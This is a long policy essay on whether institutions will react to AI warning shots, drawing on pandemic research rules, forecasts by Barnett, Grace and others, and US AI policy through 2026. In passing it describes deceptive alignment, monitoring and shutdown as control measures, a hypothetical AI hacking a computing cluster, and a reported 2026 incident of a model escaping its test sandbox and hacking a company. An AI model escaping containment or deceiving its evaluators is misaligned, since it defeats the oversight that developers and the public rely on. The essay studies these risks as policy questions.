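In a comment on the post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo questioned the fourth step. He wrote that a government can be good at one thing and bad at another that is objectively easier, and that COVID is only one example. He suggested keeping perhaps a 10% hope of sane behaviour on AI, and asked for cases where governments had done well on something harder.

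The cases people offered of institutions succeeding give limited encouragement about AI. Governments and companies did repair their computers before the year 2000, but they had a fixed deadline, and leaving computers unrepaired gave nobody an advantage over a rival. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons relied on trust, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret programme. Nuclear weapons are a better case, since many states had strong reasons to want them and only nine have them today. Lawrence Chan, another commenter, replied that both superpowers wanted to stop the spread and could put pressure on countries that depended on them for protection. The United States and China would also have to restrain themselves on AI, which is harder than restraining smaller countries. Kaj Sotala recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg concluding that things are easy to ban "as long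 as nobody really wants to have them", but a great many people want AI.

Still, Kokotajlo was right that one failure proves little. Suppose someone thinks governments are equally likely to be competent or incompetent in the relevant way, and that a competent government had a 60% chance of restricting the research and an incompetent one a 20% chance. Seeing no restriction should lower their credence in competence from 50% to 33%, which is a real change but far from conclusive.

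Fabian Schimpf doubted the first step, since officials who believed that the virus came from animals might not have seen COVID as a warning about laboratories. Rob Bensinger, whose survey of AI safety researchers came up earlier, answered that governments were also neglecting vaccine technology, which would help against a virus from any source. Oliver Habryka expected people to explain away AI accidents too, for example by blaming one company's evil boss. If Bensinger and Habryka are right, confusion about the cause helps explain the response to COVID but gives no reason to expect a better response to an AI accident.

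Soares's argument also leaves out AI companies. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, commented that his main hope for warning shots had always been that they would change the behaviour of AI developers who already took the risk seriously. Soares's evidence from pandemic policy concerns governments, so it doesn't undermine that hope.

### What has happened to pathogen research since?

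A commenter on the same Effective Altruism Forum post asked whether Soares would change his estimate if governments restricted gain-of-function research within the next year. The United States has since restricted it, though this took longer than a year.

The United States paused funding for some gain-of-function research in 2014 but later let the pause lapse, and a 2021 Senate bill to make it permanent stalled. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop or review "dangerous" gain-of-function projects. The agencies suspended 40, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on why the new rules are controversial. In July 2026 the government adopted a policy that denies federal funding to seven kinds of experiment, including those likely to make a pathogen more transmissible or better at evading the immune system. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government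 Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit prohibition of such research. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The prohibition has large gaps. It applies only to federally funded work, though a working group will consider rules for private research, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The administration has asked other countries to adopt similar restrictions, but a request is much weaker than the global ban Soares had in mind.

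Scientists also disagree about whether the policy is sensible. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks its vague wording could make it too loose or too strict in practice. About half of the suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology said in a statement quoted by CIDRAP that shutting down some of the research the policy covers would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks.

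A second policy followed on 5 November 2026, partly out of concern that AI makes dangerous pathogens easier to create. Federally funded researchers must now buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers, who have to check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. The Chinese report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) includes both praise and doubts from biosecurity experts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the change but noted that only sequences of at least 50 base pairs need screening, so an attacker could order shorter pieces from several suppliers and join them together.

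Soares's third step is therefore no longer true of the United States, though it was reasonable in 2022. Politics probably helped bring about the restrictions, since they came from an administration that favoured the theory that COVID escaped from a laboratory, although Yudkowsky and Soares had worried in August 2025 that politics might have made the problem harder to solve. The restrictions suggest that a warning can work years later, once a political faction takes up the cause.

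But the funding ban arrived more than six years after the pandemic began, and even people who asked for something like it dislike how it is written. The case now supports a milder pessimism, in which governments respond late and clumsily. How bad that would be for AI depends on how fast AI develops. A six-year delay might be tolerable if the dangerous period lasts decades, but not if it lasts two or three years.

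### What would a successful warning shot need?

Yudkowsky and Soares now make their case in a less fatalistic way. In 2022, Soares thought warning shots probably wouldn't change much, but the resources for *If Anyone Builds It* say warning shots might help if people prepare for them.

These pessimists expect the early warning signs to be ambiguous, and say that the world has so far met such signs with "a collective shrug." They also expect that any AI disaster people survive will come from a fairly weak system, and that people may draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies could say that the world quickly needed better AI for defence. But the pessimists allow that politicians might use even a minor AI disaster to ban work on superintelligence. They cite the aftermath of the September 11, 2001 attacks, when the United States overthrew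 the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks. Some officials had already wanted to do that, and the attacks gave them the chance. A shock can lead to a drastic policy, but it tends to be a policy that somebody had already prepared.

For a warning shot to lead to real restraint on AI, at least six conditions must hold. It must come early enough, be sudden and vivid enough for people to notice, and be surprising enough to change their minds. People must also blame AI for it and want less AI as a result, and somebody must have a workable policy to offer. The table applies the first five conditions to two disasters that people often mention.

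| Condition | A pandemic that someone started with AI's help | An AI-run cyberattack on power or fuel supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Early enough | Doubtful. Governments would be busy with the pandemic while AI development went on. | Probably |
| Sudden and vivid | Yes | Yes, if it disrupts daily life for days |
| Surprising | Yes | Doubtful. People already expect cyberattacks. |
| People blame AI | Doubtful. Investigators still disagree about where COVID came from. | Probably |
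| People want less AI | Doubtful. AI would help to develop treatments. | Doubtful. AI would also help the defenders. |

Past cyberattacks suggest that the attention an attack gets depends more on the disruption it causes than on the technical skill behind it. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside cybersecurity remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline did not reach the pipeline's control systems, but it led to fuel shortages and panic buying across the south-eastern United States, and the White House got involved.

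A list like this can make success look less likely than it is. If each of the six conditions has an 80% chance of holding, and they are independent, all six hold only 26% of the time. But there may be more than one warning shot. With five independent chances of 26% each, at least one succeeds 78% of the time. The chances wouldn't be fully independent, because a public that blames the terrorist and not the AI the first time may well do so again. A first accident could give officials time to prepare a policy for the second, though. Critics go further and argue that pessimists assume people would pay unrealistically little attention.

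### Which steps already assume that alignment is hard?

Much of the argument would still hold if alignment turned out to be easy. Companies would still profit from releasing systems early, outsiders would still struggle to check the companies' claims, and governments might still take six years to act.

The fire-alarm essay's observations about smoke and embarrassment concern people in general, but its conclusion that waiting for a clear sign would be disastrous also depends on alignment taking a long time. If alignment took six months, people could wait until the signs were fairly strong and still finish in time.

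Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with Apollo 1 also depends on a technical claim. NASA could learn from the fire because its engineers understood every part of the spacecraft. The If Anyone Builds It resources argue that AI developers can't learn from accidents this way, because nobody can trace an AI system's bad behaviour to its cause as engineers traced the fire to a worn wire. If so, even a conscientious company with a strict regulator would learn little from an accident.

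The assumption behind Soares's argument from COVID is easiest to see in a defence of the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum. The defender wrote that Soares thinks AGI is a much harder problem than any that governments have dealt with successfully, so relying on them would require evidence that they can do better than any government in history. The defender called the conclusion "overdetermined", meaning that it would hold even without COVID. If so, COVID adds little to the argument, and most of the pessimism about governments comes from a belief about how hard the problem is. Someone who thinks a modest testing law would be enough could accept everything Soares says about the pandemic and still expect governments to cope. Soares considered the view that AI needs only small interventions from government, and admitted that he didn't really understand it.

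Two forecasts in the replies to Soares show how much this can matter. Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot below 10%. If one happened, he gave an 80% chance that it would bring more resources and caution, and then a 70% chance that these would be enough, or 56% for both. Eli Lifland put the chance of a warning shot at 75%, but gave it less than a 1% chance of making the difference between doom and a good future. Their estimates aren't fully comparable, because Lifland considered only worlds that were otherwise heading for doom. Still, they differed most on whether the added resources and caution would be enough, which Larsen put at 70% and Lifland at 5%. Larsen said that his figure depended mainly on how hard alignment is, and Lifland explained his by saying that AI risk is generally "pretty intractable".

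The difficulty of alignment can also make institutions look better. Suppose two companies can each wait for safety research or race ahead. If both wait, each gets a payoff of 6. If only one races and there is no disaster, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both race and there is no disaster, each gets 5. If racing causes a disaster, both get nothing.

When the chance of disaster is 10%, racing alone is worth 9 on average. That is better than the 6 each company gets if both wait, so each will race even if it expects the other to wait. When the chance is 50%, racing alone is worth only 5, so a company that trusts its rival to wait does better by waiting too. If it expects the rival to race, it will still race, because 2.5 is better than 1. The harder alignment is, the more dangerous racing is, and the easier it should be to keep an agreement not to race. This works only if the companies know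 how dangerous racing is, so someone who expects them to race anyway has to explain why they would fail to see the danger or fail to trust each other.

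## Why do others expect institutions to respond well enough?

Optimists about institutions mostly think people will see the danger from AI in time. They think forecasters tend to leave out how hard people work to avoid a disaster once they see it coming. Not all of them think well of governments, and several are hopeful mainly because they expect AI to advance or spread slowly.

### Do forecasters forget that people react?

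Stefan Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argues that predictions of disaster often go wrong because they assume people won't react to a disaster they can see coming, a tendency he calls sleepwalk bias. Examples include Karl Marx's prediction of a bloody revolution that the ruling classes would fail to avert, and later predictions that the world would run short of resources.

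Schubert suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it, and forecasters don't clearly separate predictions from warnings. A warning that disaster will come if nobody acts is easy to dismiss, because everyone knows that somebody will act. An unconditional prediction of disaster is more frightening, so it may do more to prevent the disaster, which would make the prediction false. Readers who take such predictions as honest forecasts will be too pessimistic.

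He doesn't claim that people always act in time. Commenters on his post cited as counterexamples the First World War, which diplomats had more than a month to prevent, and the 2008 financial crisis. One asked for a representative sample of past warnings. That would be the proper way to measure the bias, but such a sample is hard to assemble, and without it, it is too easy to pick examples for either side.

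In response to the comments, Schubert listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. A disaster may arrive too fast, be hard to observe, or seem less pressing than other concerns. The people who could prevent it may be in conflict, or each may leave the work to others. The problem may also be technically harder than anyone thought. Many pessimists about AI believe most or all of these conditions hold. Schubert is arguing about people in general and doesn't assume that alignment is easy, but the argument is much more reassuring to someone who already expects slow, visible progress and a manageable technical problem.

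### What did Matthew Barnett expect governments to do?

Matthew Barnett, who disputed Yudkowsky's account of Japan's economy, made a similar case about AI in November 2023. He thought stories about AI catastrophe usually assume "an inattentive humanity" that will do little about the risk, leaving a small group of safety researchers to somehow prevent disaster.

One of his examples was a story by the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn. In the story, someone uses AI to make a virus that kills about a thousand people, and a medical AI hacks a large computing cluster, but the public soon forgets both, as it would forget an oil spill. Schubert had objected that people understand oil spills and don't expect each one to lead to worse ones, so an accident with a poorly understood technology that gets more powerful every year would frighten them more.

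Barnett thought the events of 2023 supported Schubert. President Biden signed an executive order on AI, Britain hosted a summit on AI safety, Congress held a hearing, and leading scientists signed a statement about the risk of extinction. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had hardly affected the economy.

Barnett also offered an explanation for why earlier writers expected so little of institutions. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky pictured a small team making a breakthrough in a basement and building an AI that could rewrite itself. He expected the resulting intelligence explosion to take weeks or hours, so governments would have had almost nothing to regulate until it was too late. Barnett agreed that inattention made sense in that scenario, but he now considered it very unlikely to happen.

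Barnett gave three reasons for expecting governments to deal with even the difficult parts of the problem:

- People think ahead, and they often listen to well-informed experts.
- AI will improve noticeably over years, so researchers will have time to study its failures and demonstrate them.
- People naturally care about not being killed by AI.

Barnett then made a checkable forecast. Oliver Habryka had told him that he didn't expect governments to adopt any tests that could withstand deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during testing while hiding aims its developers wouldn't accept. Barnett gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. He put the chance at 75–94% if AI transformed the world before then. The rules might require developers to question a model after disturbing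 its internal settings, as one might question a drunk person, or have a separate "lie detector" model assess its answers.

Barnett's forecast is only that such rules will exist, so he could win the bet even if a model fooled every test. He didn't claim that any of these methods was foolproof, and he expected regulators to tighten the rules if evidence showed that deception was very hard to catch. He also accepted that alignment could be too hard for any normal amount of regulation, but he saw no strong evidence of this. His critics mainly disagree with him about that evidence.

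Barnett also did not expect AI laws to be well written. In 1998 Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act to stop people copying films and music illegally. The law also made it a crime to get around the digital locks on a work, even when doing so infringed nobody's copyright, and some critics think this discouraged research on computer security. Barnett feared that AI laws would be clumsy in the same way, so he urged advocates to worry less about whether regulation would happen and more about its quality.

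Barnett's argument depends mostly on progress being gradual. Even people who think ahead and want to stay alive will respond too late if the dangerous period lasts only weeks.

Barnett's examples from 2023 are also weaker evidence about the default response than they seem, because groups that exist to reduce AI risk helped produce some of them. The Center for AI Safety organized the statement on extinction, and the Future of Life Institute organized an open letter calling for a pause. Barnett anticipated this objection and argued that the timing suggested a response to impressive new language models, not to a push by advocates. The models surely made people more willing to listen to the advocates, but nobody can tell how much officials would have done if the advocates had stayed silent.

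The events of 2023 undermine one argument for pessimism, that governments' earlier inaction showed they were incapable of acting. Officials may not have noticed a danger that seemed obvious to people who had seen it years before. Once they did notice, they quickly held summits and signed orders, although President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and Barnett's forecast still has eight years to run.

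### Would leaders act to save themselves?

Leaders have an unusually personal reason to take AI seriously, because an AI catastrophe could kill them too, perhaps without any smaller accident beforehand. They can usually survive an oil spill or a banking crisis, and may prefer to wait until the public demands action. If leaders understood this difference, they might prepare for AI as they do for a hostile rival power, before it attacks. Governments understood how destructive nuclear weapons would be before anyone had detonated one, and after the Second World War both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament.

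This argument doesn't depend on alignment being easy. It gets stronger as the danger grows, as does the case for two companies to hold back from racing.

However, leaders must first believe in the danger, and even those who take it seriously may fail to remove it. When governments grasped the power of the atomic bomb, they raced to build it. The superpowers never agreed on how to disarm and went on to make tens of thousands of warheads. A president who sees AI as a threat comparable to a rival army might well decide that the country needs more powerful AI than anyone else.

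Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, extends the argument from leaders to everyone. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai* (2025), Fridman asks him how likely AI is to destroy human civilization. Pichai gives no number and instead says that a large organization can achieve almost anything if its people share a goal. He thinks getting all of humanity to share one is very hard, but that a high enough risk of doom would do it. He calls this the "self-modulating aspect" of the problem.

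Pichai's reasoning is coherent. Suppose AI would have a 50% chance of destroying civilization if nobody reacted, but a danger that large would lead people to cut the risk by four-fifths. The final risk would be 10%, the same as for a danger that started at 10% and provoked no reaction. Pichai can therefore consider the underlying risk high and still be optimistic, purely because he trusts people to respond well.

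But people respond to the risk they perceive. If the real danger is 50% and almost everyone thinks it is 1%, there will be no rally. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the If Anyone Builds It resources, also object that Pichai is racing to build the technology while hoping that humanity will deal with the danger he is helping to create. Faith in a rally could make one less likely, since people who expect others to step in have less reason to do so themselves. Schubert likewise warns that optimistic predictions, too, can be self-defeating.

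### Can people slow down a valuable technology?

Predictions about what people will do by default don't determine what they could do if some of them tried. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) complained that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down almost without thinking. Some of them had spent years on the extremely ambitious goal of designing a perfectly safe superhuman AI, but they considered it unrealistic to persuade companies and governments to hold back.

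Because AI is valuable, examples of people banning things nobody wants are weak evidence that they would restrain it. Grace therefore lists technologies that probably had great economic value but still progressed slowly because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and much medical research. She writes that the Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria were killing about 500,000 people a year. Many countries have avoided genetically altering humans even though they have no explicit agreement to do so, and a scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison.

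The vaccine ban looks much like Yudkowsky's example of the infants who couldn't get fish oil, and it involves the same regulator. Yudkowsky treats the regulator's excessive caution as a sign of a broken society, while Grace treats such caution as a reason to think society could restrain AI. Both can be right, because an overcautious agency does harm when it blocks a good medicine but might save many lives by blocking a dangerous AI system.

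Grace isn't very worried about clumsy rules for a similar reason. Regulators who don't understand a technology will struggle to speed it up, but they slow things down all the time, often without meaning to. Barnett also expected clumsy rules but considered them a serious drawback. They could agree about how regulators will behave and still disagree about whether to welcome it, depending on how much delay they think AI safety needs.

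One of Grace's examples of coordination is that nearly everyone avoids eating sand. This requires no treaty or inspectors, because hardly anyone wants to eat it. She argues that if building a certain kind of AI would probably kill the people who built it, spreading good information about that danger might be almost enough to stop them.

The comparison's weakness is that nobody is likely to face such a clear choice. A company decides whether to build a system slightly better than its last one, and so far such steps have usually benefited the company. A later step might kill everyone, but companies will disagree about which one, and one that thinks the danger is further off can go ahead while the others wait. Many of Grace's examples also concern things that economies didn't yet depend on. Countries have found it much easier to restrict genetically modified crops than to give up coal, and AI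 becomes harder to restrict as more businesses rely on it.

Grace also questions whether a cautious developer should race when its rival does. In one of her examples, the rival puts everything into speed. If nobody does any safety work, advanced AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The cautious developer can race, which gives it a 50% chance of finishing first, or put everything into safety research and certainly lose. The rival would get half the benefit of that research. Even if its AI were safe, the rival would have a 5% chance of spoiling the outcome, while the cautious developer would have none.

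A rough calculation with her numbers, counting all bad and mediocre outcomes alike, favours safety research. If both race, the unsafe system creates a 14% risk whoever wins, and the rival's poor judgement adds about 2%, making 16% in total. If the cautious developer does safety research, the technical risk falls to 7% and the rival's poor judgement adds nearly 5%, making about 12%. The result depends heavily on sharing, because racing would be less risky if less than about a sixth of the benefit reached the rival. Grace presents her models only as evidence that the answer is not obvious.

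She is optimistic about the capacity to coordinate, without assuming that alignment is easy. Slowing AI down matters most if alignment is hard, because researchers would need the time. She doesn't predict that institutions will slow AI down by themselves, but she thinks gaining even a couple of years would be worthwhile, suspects that regulation could gain more, and tentatively favours trying to slow it down.

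### What if AI spreads slowly?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think institutions will have decades to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world profoundly but gradually. AI methods may improve very quickly, but companies still have to turn them into useful products, and people have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric power until owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines, and the gains took nearly forty years to show up in productivity statistics.

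They expect AI to spread even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, partly because it used information about whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In real hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to be cautious about similar tools.

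Slow adoption leaves time for ordinary regulation, which Narayanan and Kapoor think has a good record. Steamboat operators, meatpackers and early airlines all competed by skimping on safety until regulation made them bear the costs. They see a similar pattern in self-driving cars, where Waymo, known for its caution, got ahead of Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit. They concede that regulators responded slowly to social media, where it is much harder to prove that a product caused a particular harm. They also leave military AI out of their analysis.

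In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) admires the essay and sums up the usual pattern as "an early period of safety chaos" before regulation catches up. People could learn from steamboat explosions because most people were not on board, so that history is reassuring about AI only if nothing irreversible happens during the chaos.

Slow adoption also does little to stop a system that causes harm before most people have adopted it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this for deliberate misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to change how they work. A misaligned system might not have to wait either if it could escape from the company that built it.

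Their reassurance about misalignment therefore depends much more on a technical claim. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. Their measures include monitoring AI systems, limiting what the systems can access and shutting them off automatically when something goes wrong. They also expect organizations to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so one that badly misreads instructions would fail early. A system that hid its aims during those trials would be harder to deal with, but Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem". Someone like Hubinger, who worries that models will recognize tests and behave well in them, has no reason to accept that view.

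Their optimism about the technical side is unusual because they expect little from alignment itself. They think it can't prevent misuse and don't want safety to depend on it. But they consider keeping AI under human control tractable, partly because they doubt that AI will become much more capable than people who have AI to help them.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each system builds a better successor. In 2025 they thought AI researchers were nowhere close to this. But Thompson reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave it a 60% chance of happening by 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even a self-improving AI would face obstacles outside its design, such as laws and the time people need to change how they work. They add that if their view is wrong, it is more likely to be completely wrong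 than slightly wrong.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), a reply to Thompson, expresses little confidence in the American government as it is. It says that "we are not great at normal policymaking" and that decades of growing procedure have hobbled the state. It reports no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency and auditing.

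Their preferred policy nevertheless depends heavily on government. They want it to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, for example by helping hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their computer systems. Legislators would have to fund this, and many agencies would have to work together. Restricting dangerous models would require fewer people to cooperate, but Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions would fail because rival developers can match the most advanced models within months. Their conclusion that governments must get better at ordinary policymaking is a recommendation, not a forecast.

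## What have governments and AI companies done about warnings since 2023?

Governments and AI companies have done enough since 2023 to test some of the forecasts that optimists and pessimists made about them. Officials and company leaders take the danger much more seriously than they did then, and in June 2026 the US government forced two of the most advanced models offline. But Congress still hasn't passed a law on how companies build, test or release such models, and much of what American companies do about safety remains voluntary.

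| Date | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| From September 2023 | Companies publish policies on testing for severe risks | Voluntary |
| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order on AI safety | Binding until President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| From August 2025 | EU rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | Law |
| 2025–2026 | California, New York and Illinois require openness about safety | Law |
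| June 2026 | President Trump's order on government testing before release | Voluntary on paper |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's leaders suggest agreed limits on AI capabilities | Proposed |
| December 2026 | SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills | Proposed |
| 31 December 2026 | White House deadline for developers to hire outside safety auditors | A demand with no new law behind it |

### What happened to the early rules?

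Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. In January 2024, Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that companies were about to start giving the government their safety test results. The Defense Production Act is a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. In a later order, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order.

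The order lasted less than fifteen months. It shows that a government can react quickly to a new technology, but that the reaction may not last. A president can issue an executive order without a vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it the same way.

State laws have lasted better. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In December 2025 Trump signed an order against the mix of varying state laws, which the White House called costly in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), but a president can't repeal a state's law by himself. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how much California's law achieves will depend on how the state chooses to implement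 it.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the California and New York definitions of a serious safety incident cover a model that uses deception to evade its developer's controls. Matthew Barnett forecast stronger rules that would make developers look for deception, which matters because a company can only report the deception it notices. Still, both states' laws now cover a danger that many people would have considered science fiction in 2022.

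The European Union went further with its AI Act, which since August 2025 has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed in its Digital Omnibus to postpone the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The proposal left the duties on developers of the most powerful models largely unchanged, so it is weak evidence that Europe is retreating on catastrophic risk. It does suggest that even deadlines fixed in law can slip once companies complain that they aren't ready.

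### Does a new model need the government's approval?

American developers formally need no government approval to release an AI model. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Section 3(c) states that the framework does not authorize any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

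No other federal law fills the gap. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* quotes Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, as saying that no federal law covered how companies build, test or deploy the most powerful systems, and that no agency had clear authority to step in.

Within days, the government stepped in anyway and banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the move chaotic. According to Representative Ted Lieu's office in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 because both were so good at hacking. The two models, among the country's most capable, were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting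 AI Down* (2026). Then on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to customers the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI objected to making this the long-term default.

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, predicted something like this when Trump signed the order. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he described the supposedly voluntary programme as a system of involuntary preapproval. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), likewise called the framework voluntary "in name only". The administration had reportedly finished the framework in early August but hadn't published it. In mid-October outsiders still didn't know which models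 it covered, as Conner (2026) complained in *The Many Open Questions*.

So a developer needs no licence, but the government may block its model if it defies them. This power may be weak. An analysis in Just Security argues that a permit system without a statute behind it would quickly fail in court. The system has worked so far partly because companies have complied.

### What did the warnings of autumn 2026 change?

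Something close to a warning shot came in the summer of 2026, when, according to Ted Lieu's office, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from its sealed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI were all asking for more government oversight. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly.

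Washington's first reaction was roughly what a pessimist would have predicted. Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said of the companies that "they can self-police, they can self-regulate." Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports both remarks and concludes that no bill had enough support to pass. Committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Some legislators were openly pessimistic about Congress. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Senator Mark Warner said in ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

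The White House then changed course within three weeks. Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies, and on 29 September he signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House presented in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The new name does nothing for safety. An accord between the White House and the industry has the same date, but it isn't a law.

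Trump then took a more substantial step on 4 October, when he created a task force on AI (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it, and its members include the vice president and the defence secretary. The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government's responsibility should be (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026), so its report is due in early February 2027.

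Without waiting for its own report, the task force had by 4 December told developers of the most advanced models to hire external safety auditors by the end of the year. This partly met the request of a coalition of campaign groups, which had asked the Senate for compulsory independent audits in mid-September, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Congress has passed no law requiring such audits, so the deadline depends on the companies' cooperation or on the pressure the White House can apply.

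### What would the three bills do?

Congress also produced more detailed proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) |
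| Who tests the models | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
| What a release requires | Meeting safety standards that the government sets | A licence | No binding federal safety standards |

SAFE AI is the strictest. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft on 2 December. In their news release, carried by Targeted News Service, they describe the draft as the boldest legislation to date. Evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally and before the public got access. The internal-use requirement matters because a misaligned system could do damage without ever going on sale. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful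 human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would, in effect, let officials ban fully automated AI research.

In September, Adam Schiff asked in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel". On 3 December he introduced MONITOR, which would turn the administration's improvised approvals into a proper licensing system.

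FRONTIER has changed the most. Trahan wrote the original with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The draft they released in June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on that text, noted that companies would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt, but that the government could act only on large events. The December version would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte hasn't formally signed on to it.

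None of the three is close to becoming law. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should help, but Londono expects any bill to face the threat of a presidential veto (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026). Even a bill that passed quickly might come late. Most of SAFE AI would take effect only after 18 months, though emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost at once. If Trump signed it in January 2027, its main rules would begin in July 2028. Jack Clark forecasts that AI will probably be building its own successors by around then.

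### Have the companies offered to hold back?

Companies began publishing safety policies in September 2023. A policy typically sets out how the company will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Twenty companies eventually promised to write one, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). (METR is a research group that evaluates AI models.)

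A company can also weaken its own policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praised Anthropic for its transparency and its promise of outside audits, but asked it to reverse a "walk-back on pause commitments" in the latest version of its policy. The institute campaigns for a pause, so it was unlikely to approve of the change. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, which is also when the company has the strongest reason to rewrite the promise.

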